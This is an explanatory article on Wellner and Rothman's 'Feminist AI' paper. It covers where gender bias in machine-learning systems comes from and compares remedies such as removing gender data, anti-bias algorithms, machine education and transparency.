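# Wellner and Rothman's "Feminist AI": finding and remedying gender bias in machine learning

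## The article and the ideas it uses

"Feminist AI: Can We Expect Our AI Systems to Become Feminist?" is a philosophical article by Galit Wellner and Tiran Rothman about gender bias in artificial intelligence. Gender bias here means a system's tendency to misrepresent people of one gender or to treat them worse. Examples include a translation program that translates every doctor as male and a hiring tool that penalizes women. The article appeared online in 2019 and in print in 2020, in *Philosophy and Technology* 33(2), pages 191–205. Wellner (2020), in *When AI is Gender-biased*, dates it to 2019.

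Wellner came to philosophy from law and business. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists two law degrees from Tel Aviv University, three years in a law firm's litigation department and thirteen years in the high-tech industry. She earned a doctorate from Bar-Ilan University in 2014. One of her supervisors was Don Ihde, the American philosopher who founded postphenomenology, a branch of the philosophy of technology that studies how technologies shape people's experience of the world. When the article came out, she was teaching at Tel Aviv University and at the Bezalel Academy of Art and Design in Jerusalem. Her earlier work was on mobile phones, and she became interested in bias through using one. She told Rändi, in *Gender Bias in AI. Interview with Philosopher of Technology Galit Wellner*, that WhatsApp had prompted her to change correct Hebrew sentences from the female form to the male.

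Rothman is an economist. According to a company profile, Frost & Sullivan's *Tiran Rothman*, he has a doctorate in behavioural economics from the University of Haifa and was a visiting fellow at New York University's business school. It lists him as a vice president at Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy, where he leads a programme that values high-tech companies. The profile is undated, so he may have held a different post in 2019.

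Wellner and Rothman reject the common belief that AI systems are impartial in a way that people and older machines are not, because some of these systems plainly show gender and racial bias. They ask whether the bias comes from the data a system learns from or from the algorithm, and whether it is a matter of language or of something wider in society. They draw on feminist philosophy of technology, behavioural economics and postphenomenology (Wellner adapts Ihde's basic formula to AI as "I–algorithm–dataset"). They also classify the remedies that other people have proposed. In *Some Policy Recommendations to Fight Gender and Racial Biases in AI*, Wellner (2022) credits this classification to the joint article and to later work of her own.

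### How a system learns from a dataset

A machine-learning system derives its rules from a collection of examples, called its dataset, rather than following rules that a programmer wrote, as ordinary software does. UN Women's *How AI reinforces gender bias* (2025) explains this using the example of hiring.

Suppose a company has kept ten years of job applications, each with a note of whether the applicant got the job. Each application becomes a row of features, such as degree, years of experience and career breaks. Training begins with a formula that gives each feature an arbitrary weight. The formula predicts the outcome of an application, and a procedure compares the prediction with the company's decision and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This repeats over thousands of applications until the predictions stop improving. The company can then use the formula to score new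 applications.

No step in this procedure checks whether the old decisions were fair. If managers mostly hired men as scientists and women as nurses, the weights that best predict their decisions will repeat that pattern. This bias comes from the dataset, but bias can also enter earlier, when somebody chooses which data to use. In the interview with Rändi, Wellner gives the example of a popular open collection of emails from Enron, a bankrupt American company managed mostly by white men. A data scientist who does not know this may take the emails for neutral text and be surprised when the trained system turns out heavily biased.

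Bias can also come from the algorithm, as an invented example shows. Suppose the dataset holds 900 men and 100 women. One set of weights gives the right prediction for 95% of the men and 60% of the women, and another for 90% of each. The first set is right 91.5% of the time overall and the second 90%, so a procedure that maximises overall accuracy will choose the first. The women would then get less accurate predictions than the men even if every record in the dataset were true and every past decision fair. The question that Wellner and Rothman ask therefore has practical consequences, because someone who blames the dataset will want to collect more applications from women, while someone who blames the algorithm will want to change what it maximises.

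Whether bias comes from the data or the algorithm is also hard to settle, partly because of the word "algorithm". Wellner uses it for any software that takes part in processing data, which includes both the procedure that adjusts the weights and the finished formula that training produces. After training, the weights encode the managers' old preferences, so the bias is "in the algorithm" even though it came from the data. People who argue about data versus algorithm do not always distinguish where a bias started from where it is now. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford University project, adds that bias can also come from the way an organisation deploys the system. A tool that a company trained on applications from engineers might do harm when the same company uses it to choose nurses.

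### Feminist philosophy of technology and behavioural economics

Feminist philosophers of technology judge a device by how it affects women's lives and position in society, regardless of who built it or what the builders intended. Wellner's example in her solo article is the car safety belt, which fits the female chest badly and is therefore uncomfortable for women. She argues that people would have accepted a belt designed for all passengers more readily, and that it would have saved more lives. She gives no figures, so the claim about lives is best taken as a plausible guess, but the observation about fit does not depend on it. An engineer who takes one kind of body as the standard produces a worse device for everyone else, even without ill will.

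Software can go wrong in the same way. In the interview, Wellner mentions an app that counts steps to check whether its user walks enough. Step length varies and is usually shorter for women, so an app that assumes a single length will misjudge many women. She generally holds that consequences matter whether or not anyone planned them. She also has a practical reason for this view, which is that outsiders can rarely find out what the designers meant to do, because companies keep their algorithms as trade secrets and bind their developers with non-disclosure agreements.

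Behavioural economics, the study of how people actually make economic choices, contributes evidence such as the market studies Wellner used in her solo article. In *How Many Cents on the Dollar?*, Kricheli-Katz and Regev compared women and men as sellers on eBay, using all auctions of the site's most popular products by private sellers between 2009 and 2012. Women received fewer bids and lower final prices than equally qualified men selling exactly the same product. They got about 80 cents for every dollar a man got for new items and, as Wellner reports, 97 cents for used ones. She also cites Arianne Barzilay and Anat Ben-David, who studied gig-work platforms in 2016. Women there worked more hours than men and earned on average two thirds as much per hour.

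Human buyers on eBay bid less when the seller was a woman; no algorithm set the prices. This matters for AI because a pricing tool trained on those auctions could learn to suggest lower prices to women sellers, and it would be predicting the market correctly. The result is evidence for the wider of the two explanations in Wellner and Rothman's question, which involves society as well as language, since the lower price has nothing to do with grammar or with which words tend to appear together. Wellner makes a related point about the newer platforms. The pay gap appeared on them too, even though they did not inherit decades of biased company records and had a chance to start fresh.

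### Postphenomenology and Ihde's four relations

Phenomenology is the philosophical study of experience. Ihde's postphenomenology extends it to devices, through which people now experience much of the world and which older phenomenology dealt with only in a limited way. In his account, a technology mediates between a person and the world, changing both what the person can perceive and what the person can do. Ihde wrote this as the formula "I – technology – world", and in 1990 he distinguished four relations by varying its punctuation.

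| Relation | Formula | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment | (I – technology) → world | Riding a bicycle |
| Hermeneutic | I → (technology – world) | Reading a rain gauge |
| Alterity | I → technology (– world) | Using a cash machine |
| Background | I → (technology –) world | Writing by the light of a lamp |

A dash marks a link between two elements. The arrow stands for intentionality, which in philosophy means directedness towards something, not having a plan or purpose. Parentheses around two whole elements mean that the pair works as a unit. The cyclist and the bicycle move through the street together, and the person who reads the gauge treats the number as the rain. Parentheses around one element and a loose dash mean that the element has dropped out of attention. At the cash machine, the customer deals with the machine as a partner in a sort of dialogue and forgets the world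 behind it. The lamp itself drops out of the writer's attention until it fails.

Wellner attaches a case of gender bias to each relation. For embodiment she uses the safety belt, which becomes almost part of the passenger if it fits but not if it chafes. Her hermeneutic case, which requires counting language as a technology, comes from Hebrew, where "you" and the verb forms carry gender. Assembly instructions often addressed a man and recipes a woman, until writers began to use plural or neutral forms. For alterity, her case is that anyone who builds a robot or a chatbot as a conversation partner has to decide which gender to give it, if any. Her background case, household appliances in the early twentieth century, comes from a 1976 study by Ruth Schwartz Cowan. The appliances' design and marketing helped make women the family's cleaner and cook, and hardly anyone noticed, because people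 stop paying attention to appliances.

In all four formulas the arrow starts from the "I", so the human being is the active party and the technology at most carries or colours that person's attention. Peter-Paul Verbeek, a Dutch philosopher in the same school, loosened this view in 2008 with the idea of technological intentionality, which holds that a technology is itself directed towards particular aspects of reality. A thermometer, for instance, picks out the temperature of a room and nothing else about it. Verbeek claimed that what an artefact does between people and the world goes beyond what its designers and users intended, and that it helps to shape both people's experience and the people themselves. He did not think that artefacts are conscious or can form intentions by themselves. Wellner's gloss is looser, since she describes technological intentionality as an ability of technologies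 to form intentions. Verbeek's narrower version is enough for discussing bias, because it allows a hiring system to be directed at, say, unbroken careers, and so away from many women, even if the programmer is not sexist and the system has no intentions of its own.

Postphenomenologists themselves point out limits in the formula. They hold that person, device and world shape one another, but the formula makes the three look separate and already complete. Rosenberger (2024), in *The Activist Potential of Postmodern Phenomenology of Technology*, treats it as a provisional way of putting their view in ordinary language. Rosenberger also grants that postphenomenology includes no political or ethical theory. It has no account of rights, for example, and Ihde himself often hesitated to criticise technological trends. Wellner likewise calls ethics at best "a hidden layer" of the formula. The formula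 can describe a belt that fits men and chafes women, but it has no term for whether that is wrong, so Wellner and Rothman need the feminist half of their material to make that judgement.

### What "feminist" means in the title

In feminist philosophy of technology, whether a technology counts as feminist depends on its effects on equality. That sense of the word fits the article, which Wellner first presented as a talk with the same title at a workshop in that field in Vienna in October 2018. "Feminist AI" here does not mean an AI system that has political opinions or sides with women against men. The problem that Wellner and Rothman set out is also wider than gender, since they discuss gender and racial bias together from the start.

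Wellner's later remarks support the same reading. She told Rändi that she admires Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* and Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's *Data Feminism*, two books on the harm that data and algorithms do, as examples of feminism "in a broad sense", by which she meant feminism relevant to everyone concerned about inequality, including men. In 2022 she gave a conference talk on a feminist approach to AI, subtitled "Beyond gender analysis". These remarks came years after the article and cannot settle what "feminist" meant in 2019, but they fit the article's opening well. On this reading, the question in the title is whether an AI system can come to treat people equally when its examples come from an unequal world.

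## How to find where the gender bias comes from

A biased result doesn't show what caused it. If a translation program calls every doctor "he", the sentences it learned from may mostly be about male doctors. Its rule for choosing between "he" and "she" may favour the more common word. Or most doctors may have been men where and when those sentences were written. All three can be true at once. An investigator can separate them by changing one thing while keeping the rest the same, or by comparing the output with an independent measurement.

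### Word associations in the dataset

The best-known evidence that gender bias comes from the data is in Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan's *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words. Someone who pairs female names with family words faster than with career words probably associates women with family.

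Software has no comparable reaction time, so Caliskan and colleagues measured similarity between words instead. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (300 in this case) computed from the words that occur near it. Words that keep similar company get similar lists. The embeddings came ready-made from GloVe, a widely used method that its developers had run on about 840 billion words of web text. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists. The association of a word w with two sets of words, A and B, is then a difference between averages:

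s(w, A, B) = average of cos(w, a) over A − average of cos(w, b) over B

A word's score is its average similarity to a set of male words minus its average similarity to a set of female words. In an invented example, "algebra" has averages of 0.40 and 0.30, so it scores 0.10, and "poetry" has averages of 0.25 and 0.45, so it scores −0.20. The test scores every word in two groups, such as mathematics and the arts, subtracts one group's average score from the other's, and divides by the standard deviation of all the scores. The result is an effect size, and psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large.

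| Association | Effect size in people | Effect size in embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers with pleasant words, insects with unpleasant ones | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Male names with career, female names with family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics with male words, arts with female ones | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Science with male words, arts with female ones | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The numbers in the two columns can't be compared directly, because the "subjects" in the second are words. The three gender results also used short lists, with eight words in each set. Still, Caliskan and colleagues reproduced every human association they tested, and the same procedure found both harmful associations and harmless ones, such as the one about flowers.

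For 50 occupations, they also compared how strongly the embeddings associated each word with women to the percentage of American workers in that job who were women in 2015. The correlation was 0.90, even though the embeddings were learned from text alone.

Wellner reads this work as placing the bias in the dataset and treating the algorithm as neutral. The study itself is less clear-cut, because it measured the text and the embedding method together. According to the study, methods like GloVe compress the raw counts of which words occur together, and this greatly strengthens the associations. Earlier pilot work with raw counts had found much weaker ones. But a method can strengthen associations without creating them, and a second body of text with a different embedding gave similar results, so a quirk of GloVe is unlikely.

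### Translating sentences that have no gender

Translation offers a simpler test, because some languages require gender where others omit it. Turkish, for example, has one pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and "it". *Google Translate's gender bias pairs "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy"*, a 2017 article on the news site Quartz, reported the results of running a list of short Turkish sentences through Google Translate. The Turkish pronoun didn't indicate gender, so the program had to choose one.

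Of 25 occupations, 20 came out as "he", including soldier, doctor, engineer and president. Four came out as "she" (teacher, nurse, nanny and singer), and police officer came out as "he-she". Stereotypes would explain "she" for nurse and nanny, but secretary and florist also came out as "he", which looks more like a masculine default.

Wellner reports that the program made positive attributes male and "lazy" female, but the full list is more mixed. "Hard working" and "strong" were male, but so were "weak" and "pessimistic", while "optimistic" was female. "Beautiful" was female, but "very beautiful" was male. We can't safely infer a pattern of praise and blame from a journalist's list of eleven adjectives.

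Quartz largely excused Google, arguing that the program only reflected a bias already in its texts. It pointed out that the program used "she" when translating the Estonian for "he or she is a doctor", perhaps because the Estonian texts were less biased. Google later accepted part of the criticism. In *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate*, Kuczmarski (2018) announced that Turkish sentences of this kind would get both a feminine and a masculine translation, so the original test is now out of date.

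Translation programs sometimes get gender wrong even when the original text states it. AlgorithmWatch's *Female historians and male nurses do not exist* describes a test of 11 occupations and 440 translation pairs among German, Italian, Polish, Spanish and French, all of which mark gender. Google often changed the gender to fit a stereotype. The German "die Präsidentin", a female president, became the Italian "il presidente", and a male nurse in German became a female one in French. One possible cause is that the program translates through English, in which "president" and "nurse" have no gender. If so, adding more German sentences about female presidents to the training data would not help much, because the gender would still be lost in the English step.

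### How an algorithm can add to the bias

In *Design AI so that it's fair*, Zou and Schiebinger (2018) accept that training data are a major source of bias, but they also point to algorithms that maximise overall accuracy even when this makes them less accurate for a smaller group. They report that masculine pronouns are twice as common as feminine ones in English texts, down from four times as common in the 1960s. Because of this imbalance, a translation program can default to masculine pronouns.

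Always picking the likelier word can add to the bias in a dataset. Suppose 70 of 100 training sentences about doctors contain "he" and 30 contain "she". A system that follows this rule will write "he" all 100 times. Its developers have a reason to prefer the rule, since it is right 70% of the time on such sentences, while choosing "he" and "she" at random in the proportion 70 to 30 would be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An even split would produce 50 uses of "he", so the system produces 50 extra, of which the dataset accounts for 20 and the rule for 30.

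The example also suggests a way to test whether the bias comes from the data or the rule. A developer can add sentences about female doctors until "he" falls to 55 in 100, then retrain the system. If the share of "he" in the output falls with the share in the data, the bias comes from the data. If the output stays at 100, the bias comes from the rule, and the output won't change until "she" becomes more common than "he" in the data.

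The output can also become part of the data. Zou and Schiebinger warn that every "he said" a translation program produces by default raises the frequency of the masculine pronoun on the web. In the doctor example, a new dataset made of the 100 original sentences and 100 machine translations would contain "he" in 170 of its 200 sentences, or 85%, even if nobody's opinion of doctors had changed.

Researchers have also measured amplification outside translation. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites 2017 work by Zhao and colleagues in which models that labelled objects and actions in images showed more gender bias than their training data. That finding rules out the simplest defence of the algorithm, that it only mirrors its data.

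In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Cathy O'Neil argues instead that bias can come from what designers decide to measure. Wellner summarises this as the claim that an algorithm's logic alone can produce a bias, whatever data it receives. O'Neil's example is a system for finding the worst teachers in public schools. If its designers use pupils' grades as the only measure, it will keep marking down teachers in the lowest-ranking schools, even if those teachers do excellent work. The schools dismiss them, private schools eventually hire them, and the public system stays weak. Even if every grade is correct, the system is wrong to treat grades as a measure of teaching, and adding more correct grades won't fix that.

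### Why language is too narrow an explanation

Caliskan and colleagues suggest that people may acquire prejudice simply by repeating patterns they absorbed with their language, and that researchers should rule out this linguistic explanation before blaming institutions. Lewis and Lupyan (2020) found, across 25 languages and 656,636 people, that the gender associations in a language's statistics strongly predicted the implicit associations of its speakers. This is a correlation, however. Speakers may learn stereotypes from their language, but they also write the texts, and both their associations and the texts may reflect which jobs men and women do.

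Wellner and Rothman judge the linguistic explanation too narrow, and the lower bids for women sellers on eBay support this view. Wellner's companion article adds the example of a credit card that Apple launched with Goldman Sachs and Mastercard. An entrepreneur found that his wife's credit limit was much lower than his, although they filed their taxes jointly and owned their property equally. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, then found that his limit was ten times his wife's. Two couples are not enough to establish that gender was the cause, because the bank may have considered another difference between the spouses, such as their borrowing histories. But a test of word associations would not find the cause of these differences in bids or credit limits.

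Even textual data record decisions that people and institutions made. Zou and Schiebinger give the example of Wikipedia, where fewer than 18% of biographies were about women in 2018. Those articles mentioned romantic partners and family more often than men's did. They also linked to articles about men more often than the reverse, which made men more visible to search engines. A system trained on Wikipedia would learn these as patterns in text, though they began with editors' choices about whom to describe and how. The 0.90 correlation with employment figures can be read in the same way. It shows that text reflects the labour market, so it makes little sense to ask whether a bias comes from language or from society. It is more useful to ask how much of the bias would remain if the text were different but society were the same.

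### The dispute over job advertisements

Researchers have used online advertising to try to separate the causes of gender bias. Gendered Innovations' *Machine Learning* cites a 2015 study by Datta and colleagues in which Google was five times more likely to offer men advertisements for highly paid executive jobs. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker proposed that such a gap could come from the price of advertising rather than from a stereotype an algorithm had learned. Their own advertisement for careers in science and technology had reached more men than women, although the women who saw it were more likely to click. They argued that women are expensive to reach because they control much household spending and many advertisers compete for them. An advertiser with a modest bid therefore loses the auctions for women and wins those for men, even if the system has learned no stereotype about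 women and science.

Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested this by buying more than $8,500 of advertisements on Facebook (*Discrimination through optimization*, 2019). They first ran one advertisement, aimed at the same audience each time, with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The share of men among those who saw it fell from over 55% at the lowest budgets to under 45% at the highest. Price therefore matters, in the direction that Lambrecht and Tucker had predicted.

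Then they kept the budget fixed and varied the content. They advertised eleven kinds of job, with five pictures for each: a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman and a scene without people. All the advertisements ran at the same time for 24 hours, with the same target audience and bidding strategy. Those for lumber jobs reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while those for janitors reached one that was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme case, an advertisement for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female. Every advertisement competed with the same advertisers for the same people, so the price of reaching women could not explain why the lumber and janitor audiences differed.

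Clicks by men probably don't explain why Facebook showed the lumber advertisements mostly to men. Ali and colleagues had tested the effect of clicks with pairs of advertisements for bodybuilding and cosmetics. The audiences were skewed from the start, before clicks could accumulate. When the researchers swapped the pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked.

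In a further experiment, the researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square while the image data remained in the file. When aimed at all American users, the "male" pictures reached an audience that was about 58% men, and the "female" pictures reached one that was about 44% men. Since viewers couldn't see any difference between the pictures, Facebook's software must have been classifying them and predicting who would find them relevant.

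Wellner is half right to present these results as evidence against Lambrecht and Tucker and to conclude that the bias is probably in the algorithm. Ali and colleagues confirmed the price effect but also found a second effect. They traced it to Facebook's predictions, but because they worked from outside the company, they could not tell why Facebook's system predicted as it did. The predictions draw on records of how users responded to earlier advertisements, so a bias in the trained algorithm may have started in its dataset. The experiment separates the effect of the auction from that of the predictions very well, but it cannot show whether the bias in the predictions came from the data behind them.

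### I–algorithm–dataset

Wellner's companion article starts from the person affected rather than from the debate over whether bias comes from the data or the algorithm. She replaces "technology" in Ihde's formula with "algorithm" and "world" with "dataset", because an AI system has access to its surroundings only as data. She also gives each of Ihde's relations a counterpart.

| Relation in Wellner's scheme | Ihde's counterpart | Formula | Case |
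|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic body | Embodiment | (I ← algorithm) → dataset | Face recognition at a border |
| Maximum opacity | Hermeneutic | I ← (algorithm – dataset) | Facebook's photo search |
| "Her" | Alterity | I ← algorithm (– dataset) | Female voice assistants |
| Background collection | Background | (I ←) algorithm → dataset | Amazon's recruiting tool |

The main change is that the first arrow now points at the person, whom the algorithm measures, addresses or sorts. Where a second arrow points to the dataset, the system is directed at the data. In the bodily relation, the system also stores its results in the dataset for later use.

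An automated border gate opens if its algorithm matches a traveller's face to a record. Wellner argues that women with darker skin will more often have to queue for a human officer. She cites error rates of 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men from *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. But as Zou and Schiebinger describe the study, it tested commercial systems that guess whether a face is male or female. A border gate has to decide whether two pictures show the same person, which is a different task with its own error rates. The figures show that one kind of face analysis failed darker-skinned women badly, but they can't be used to predict how often these women would have to queue at a gate.

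Under maximum opacity, a person sees only the combined result of the algorithm and the dataset and cannot inspect either. Wellner retells a *Wired* report that Facebook treated a search for "photos of my male friends" as a typo for "female friends" and showed women in bathing suits. Facebook called it a bug, which put the fault in the algorithm. *Wired* blamed the dataset, and indirectly the users whose sexist searches had filled it. The person searching had no way to tell which explanation was right.

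Wellner takes the name "Her" from Spike Jonze's 2013 film about a man who falls in love with his phone's operating system. It describes a relation in which the algorithm is a partner in a dialogue and the dataset is no longer visible. Wellner's example is the voice assistant with a woman's name and voice, such as Siri or Cortana, which leads users to expect an obedient woman before any conversation starts. This bias can occur without a skewed dataset, because someone at the company chose the name and the voice.

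In background collection, the person is less aware of the technology. Amazon, for example, built a tool to score job applicants' CVs and trained it on the company's own employment history. Most of the people in that data were men, and the tool treated being male as part of what made a good candidate. Amazon found that the tool did not recommend women for software jobs and abandoned the project. Applicants scored by such a tool do not know why they failed and may not know that it exists, which is why Wellner puts the "I" in parentheses.

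The scheme is good at showing how a bias reaches people and what they can notice about it, but it is weaker on causes. It replaces Ihde's "world" with "dataset", which leaves no separate place for the society that produced the data, although Wellner and Rothman argue that the bias extends beyond language into society.

### Why the source matters for a repair

Wellner says that, from the user's perspective, "it makes no difference" whether the bias is in the algorithm or the dataset. This is reasonable for someone with a complaint, because the woman who never saw the lumber job lost the same opportunity either way, and Facebook is responsible for both. Wellner adds that machine learning ties the two so closely that one can treat them as a single entity.

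Anyone repairing a biased system needs to know where the bias came from, because different causes need different remedies. If Amazon's tool went wrong because it was trained on too few examples of successful women, more examples might help. If managers had unfairly rejected women in the past, training on more of their records would make the tool better at repeating those decisions. In the doctor example, moving the data from 70 to 55 in 100 would cost money and change nothing. Retraining a model also wouldn't help an advertiser whose budget is too small to win auctions to show ads to women.

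In *From Explaining to Diagnosing*, Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh make the same distinction for automated decisions in general. They argue that techniques for explaining a system's decisions can help reveal a bias, but that research has paid too little attention to whether the bias originates in the system or mirrors inequality outside it. In their view, the right response depends heavily on which it is. For instance, an explanation might show that a hiring tool gave weight to career breaks, but not whether the tool exaggerated their importance or employers really do penalize them.

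The source of gender bias is harder to find in today's language models because developers adjust them after the main training. Franziska Sofia Hafner of the Oxford Internet Institute, who studied gender in language models with Ana Valdivia and Luc Rocher, reports that early models answered the question "What is a woman?" with misogynistic stereotypes and that modern ones refuse to answer it. A refusal is poor evidence about the associations a model has learned. Stefanie Urchs, in a thesis at the University of Munich, tested models with prompts and found that attempts to reduce discrimination after training can create new distortions. Given neutral prompts, models could produce too many female characters, the reverse of what the Turkish sentences had shown. A model that describes equal numbers of male and female doctors might have learned from balanced data, or it might have learned a male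 default that a later correction happens to cancel. To find out, an investigator would have to test the model before and after the correction, but outsiders can seldom get the earlier version.

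## How to choose among the remedies

Wellner's 2022 companion article sorts the proposed remedies into five groups: leaving gender out of the dataset, transparency, anti-bias algorithms, machine education and keeping a human in the loop. For the idea of machine education, she cites her joint article with Rothman. A company can combine several remedies, but some conflict. For instance, a company that deletes gender from its records can no longer use the many anti-bias algorithms that require data on which applicants are women.

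### Leaving gender out of the data

The simplest remedy is to delete the gender column before training. This takes little work, is easy to explain, and stops the model from using gender directly. But software can still infer an unrecorded feature from recorded ones, called proxies. Wellner reports that when developers left out race, an algorithm used addresses instead, and neighbourhoods came to stand for the race of most people who lived there.

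An invented example shows how much damage a proxy can do. A company has records of 500 men and 500 women who applied for jobs. Its managers hired 200 of the men and 100 of the women. They considered only gender, not career breaks, which 80% of the women and 20% of the men had taken.

The group with a career break therefore contains 400 women and 100 men. The managers hired 20% of those women and 40% of those men, or 120 of the 500 people (24%). The group without a break contains 100 women and 400 men, and at the same rates the managers hired 180 of them (36%). A model trained without the gender column will give lower scores to applicants with a career break. Suppose the company now fills 300 places with the highest scorers and picks at random among equal scores. All 300 will come from the group without a break, so the company will hire about 240 men and 60 women, and women's share of the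 jobs will fall from a third to a fifth.

Deleting the column still did some good. If the model had kept it, it would have scored every man at 40% and every woman at 20%, and the same rule would have given all 300 places to men. Much of the damage comes from that rule, which excludes the lower-scoring group entirely because of a gap of 12 percentage points. If the company instead drew lots, with each applicant's chance equal to their score, it would hire about 168 men and 132 women. That is more equal than the managers' record, because a career break only roughly indicates gender.

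The company could delete career breaks as well, but other columns, such as part-time work, might then serve as proxies for gender. Some columns that correlate with gender also contain real information about the job, so deleting every possible proxy would leave the model with little to learn from.

The company can easily detect this failure if it keeps gender in a separate file that the model never uses. It can then count the women among the people it selects and try to guess gender from the remaining columns. In the example, guessing "woman" for everyone with a career break and "man" for everyone else is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A company that has deleted gender everywhere can't run either check.

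Firms that sell hiring software advertise this remedy. In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (2022), Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth argue that two of these firms' claims are misleading. The first is that AI can assess candidates objectively once its makers remove gender and race from the system. The second is that removing them makes recruitment fairer and lays the foundations of a truly meritocratic culture. The company in the example could truthfully say that its model has no gender column, even though it hires 40 fewer women than its prejudiced managers did.

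Hiding gender may work better against a prejudiced person than against a trained model. Ray Fisman and Michael Luca proposed in 2016 that platforms such as Airbnb show pictures of hosts only after the parties have confirmed the transaction. A guest choosing a room doesn't have thousands of records from which to work out a proxy for gender. Wellner objects that indirect references to gender remain and that the risk merely moves to a later stage. A first name often reveals a host's gender, so the platform would have to hide names too.

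### Anti-bias algorithms

Many anti-bias algorithms take the opposite approach and use gender to cancel its effect. O'Connor and Liu (2023), in *Gender bias perpetuation and mitigation in AI technologies*, describe AI Fairness 360, a 2018 toolkit whose methods change the training data, the learning algorithm or the predictions.

In the hiring example, a developer could change the data by weighting the records. Each hired woman would count as 1.5 people, each hired man as 0.75, each rejected woman as 0.875 and each rejected man as about 1.17. The weighted totals would still be 500 women and 500 men, but the hiring rate would be 30% for both. It would also be 30% with or without a career break, so the weighted data would no longer lead the model to score applicants without a break higher. Choosing at random among applicants with equal scores would then give men and women about 150 places each.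 Alternatively, the developer could change the learning algorithm by penalising it whenever it gives men higher scores on average, or leave the model unchanged and select the 150 highest-scoring men and the 150 highest-scoring women.

These weights give the right answer only because prejudice causes the whole difference in the example. In real records, some of the difference may have other causes, and someone has to decide what a fair result would be.

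Google faced that question with Smart Compose, a Gmail feature that suggests text as people write. When users typed that they were meeting an investor next week, it suggested "Do you want to meet him?" and did not offer "her". Wellner reports Google's explanation that most investors are men, so the suggestion would fit most cases. She replies that the resulting emails go back into the system and reinforce the suggestion, even if the number of female investors rises. Google eventually stopped the feature from making suggestions that needed a gendered pronoun.

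Muting is quick, and it breaks this loop because people then type the pronoun themselves. But it leaves the association between investors and men in the model, where it may affect suggestions that contain no pronoun, and it removes the sign that had alerted users to the problem. Wellner wonders why Google did not change the algorithm or present several options. If the program offered both "him" and "her", the writer, who presumably knows the investor, could choose. This would work even if the developers didn't know how many investors were women. The drawbacks are that two suggestions take up more of a small screen, one has to come first, and the two pronouns don't suit everybody.

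Google did offer both genders when it changed how Translate handled Turkish. The difference makes some sense, because an English translation usually needs a pronoun, while an email program can leave the suggestion out. For the email program, though, "Do you want to meet them?" would also have worked.

Google's defence assumes that a program should match the world as it is, but Translate did not meet even that standard. O'Connor and Liu describe a 2018 test with twelve languages that have gender-neutral pronouns. Women made up about 36% of the American workforce in the occupations tested, but only about 12% of the translations used a female pronoun. For management jobs the figures were about 40% and 11%. Developers can't tell from these figures which target is right, but matching the workforce would mean tripling the overall share of female pronouns, and using them in half the translations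 would mean more than quadrupling it.

Wellner's main objection to anti-bias algorithms is that developers have to say in advance which bias they want to avoid or which attributes are sensitive, but most biases come to light only after a system is running and has done some harm. This is a good reason to keep testing, but it hardly justifies delaying action against bias. Fisman and Luca argued that when designers ignore race and gender, their algorithm will often have almost no chance of producing equality by accident.

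To see whether such a repair has worked, developers need separate figures for women and men. *Dealing with Gender Bias Issues in Data-Algorithmic Processes* recommends measuring accuracy for each gender, comparing several measures of fairness and periodically analysing how people use an algorithm and with what results. Developers should also check for overcorrection, since Urchs found that corrected language models could produce too many female characters.

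### Machine education

Wellner describes the developer in ordinary machine learning as a teacher who warns the algorithm about sensitive parameters during training. Machine education would add self-reflection and the forecasting of several scenarios for different social settings. In practice, she suggests that supervising software would act as a "moral compass" by identifying biases and altering the dataset. This software could be a separate program, a feature of an existing one, or part of a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other.

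In hiring, one network in such a pair might score the applicants while the other tries to guess each applicant's gender from the score. In the example above, the guesses would at first be right 80% of the time, because most people with the lower score are women. Training would then adjust the first network's scores until the guesses were no better than chance.

Developers can already do this, and O'Connor and Liu list adversarial learning among the existing ways to reduce bias. But the pair of networks removes the connection with gender only because a developer chose gender for one of them to guess, so it is still an anti-bias algorithm. Machine education would be something new only if it could find biases that nobody had specified, and Wellner admits that it is hard to turn an ethical question into a set of binary decisions.

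In her companion article, Wellner turns to the ethics of care, as developed by the philosopher Michel Puech. She argues that care resembles machine learning because both adapt to real situations instead of starting from fixed rules. But the hiring model also adapted to real decisions without a fixed rule, which is how it learned to prefer men. A supervisor trained on the same decisions would need some other standard to find fault with them.

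Wellner told Rändi that machine education was the least developed of the five remedies and might have the biggest potential. CAIS, a German institute for internet research, describes a project of hers that aimed to define what makes an AI system gender-just and study how such systems can adopt social values. Its planned outcome was a research proposal, not a working system. Anyone who builds one could test it by planting a known bias in invented data and checking whether the supervisor finds it.

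### Transparency

Researchers have already used planted bias to test software that explains a model's decisions, which is one form of transparency. Wellner notes that transparency need not mean publishing the code, which is unlikely to reveal a bias. Zou and Schiebinger proposed "nutrition labels" for datasets, prepared by data curators. With a label on the Enron emails, a data scientist could have learned who wrote them. O'Neil wants developers to disclose their guiding logic and early choices, such as the decision to judge teachers by pupils' grades. IBM recommended in 2018 that systems show which factors pushed a decision one way or the other and how confident the system was. Wellner also told Rändi that companies could share cases in which their systems gave biased results, following what she called a "me too" logic.

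All of this helps people challenge a decision or find out what needs repair. Companies resist it to protect trade secrets. But even a company that discloses everything it knows may give a misleading picture. *Ameliorating Algorithmic Bias, or Why Explainable AI Needs Feminist Philosophy* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) shows this with an invented hiring system.

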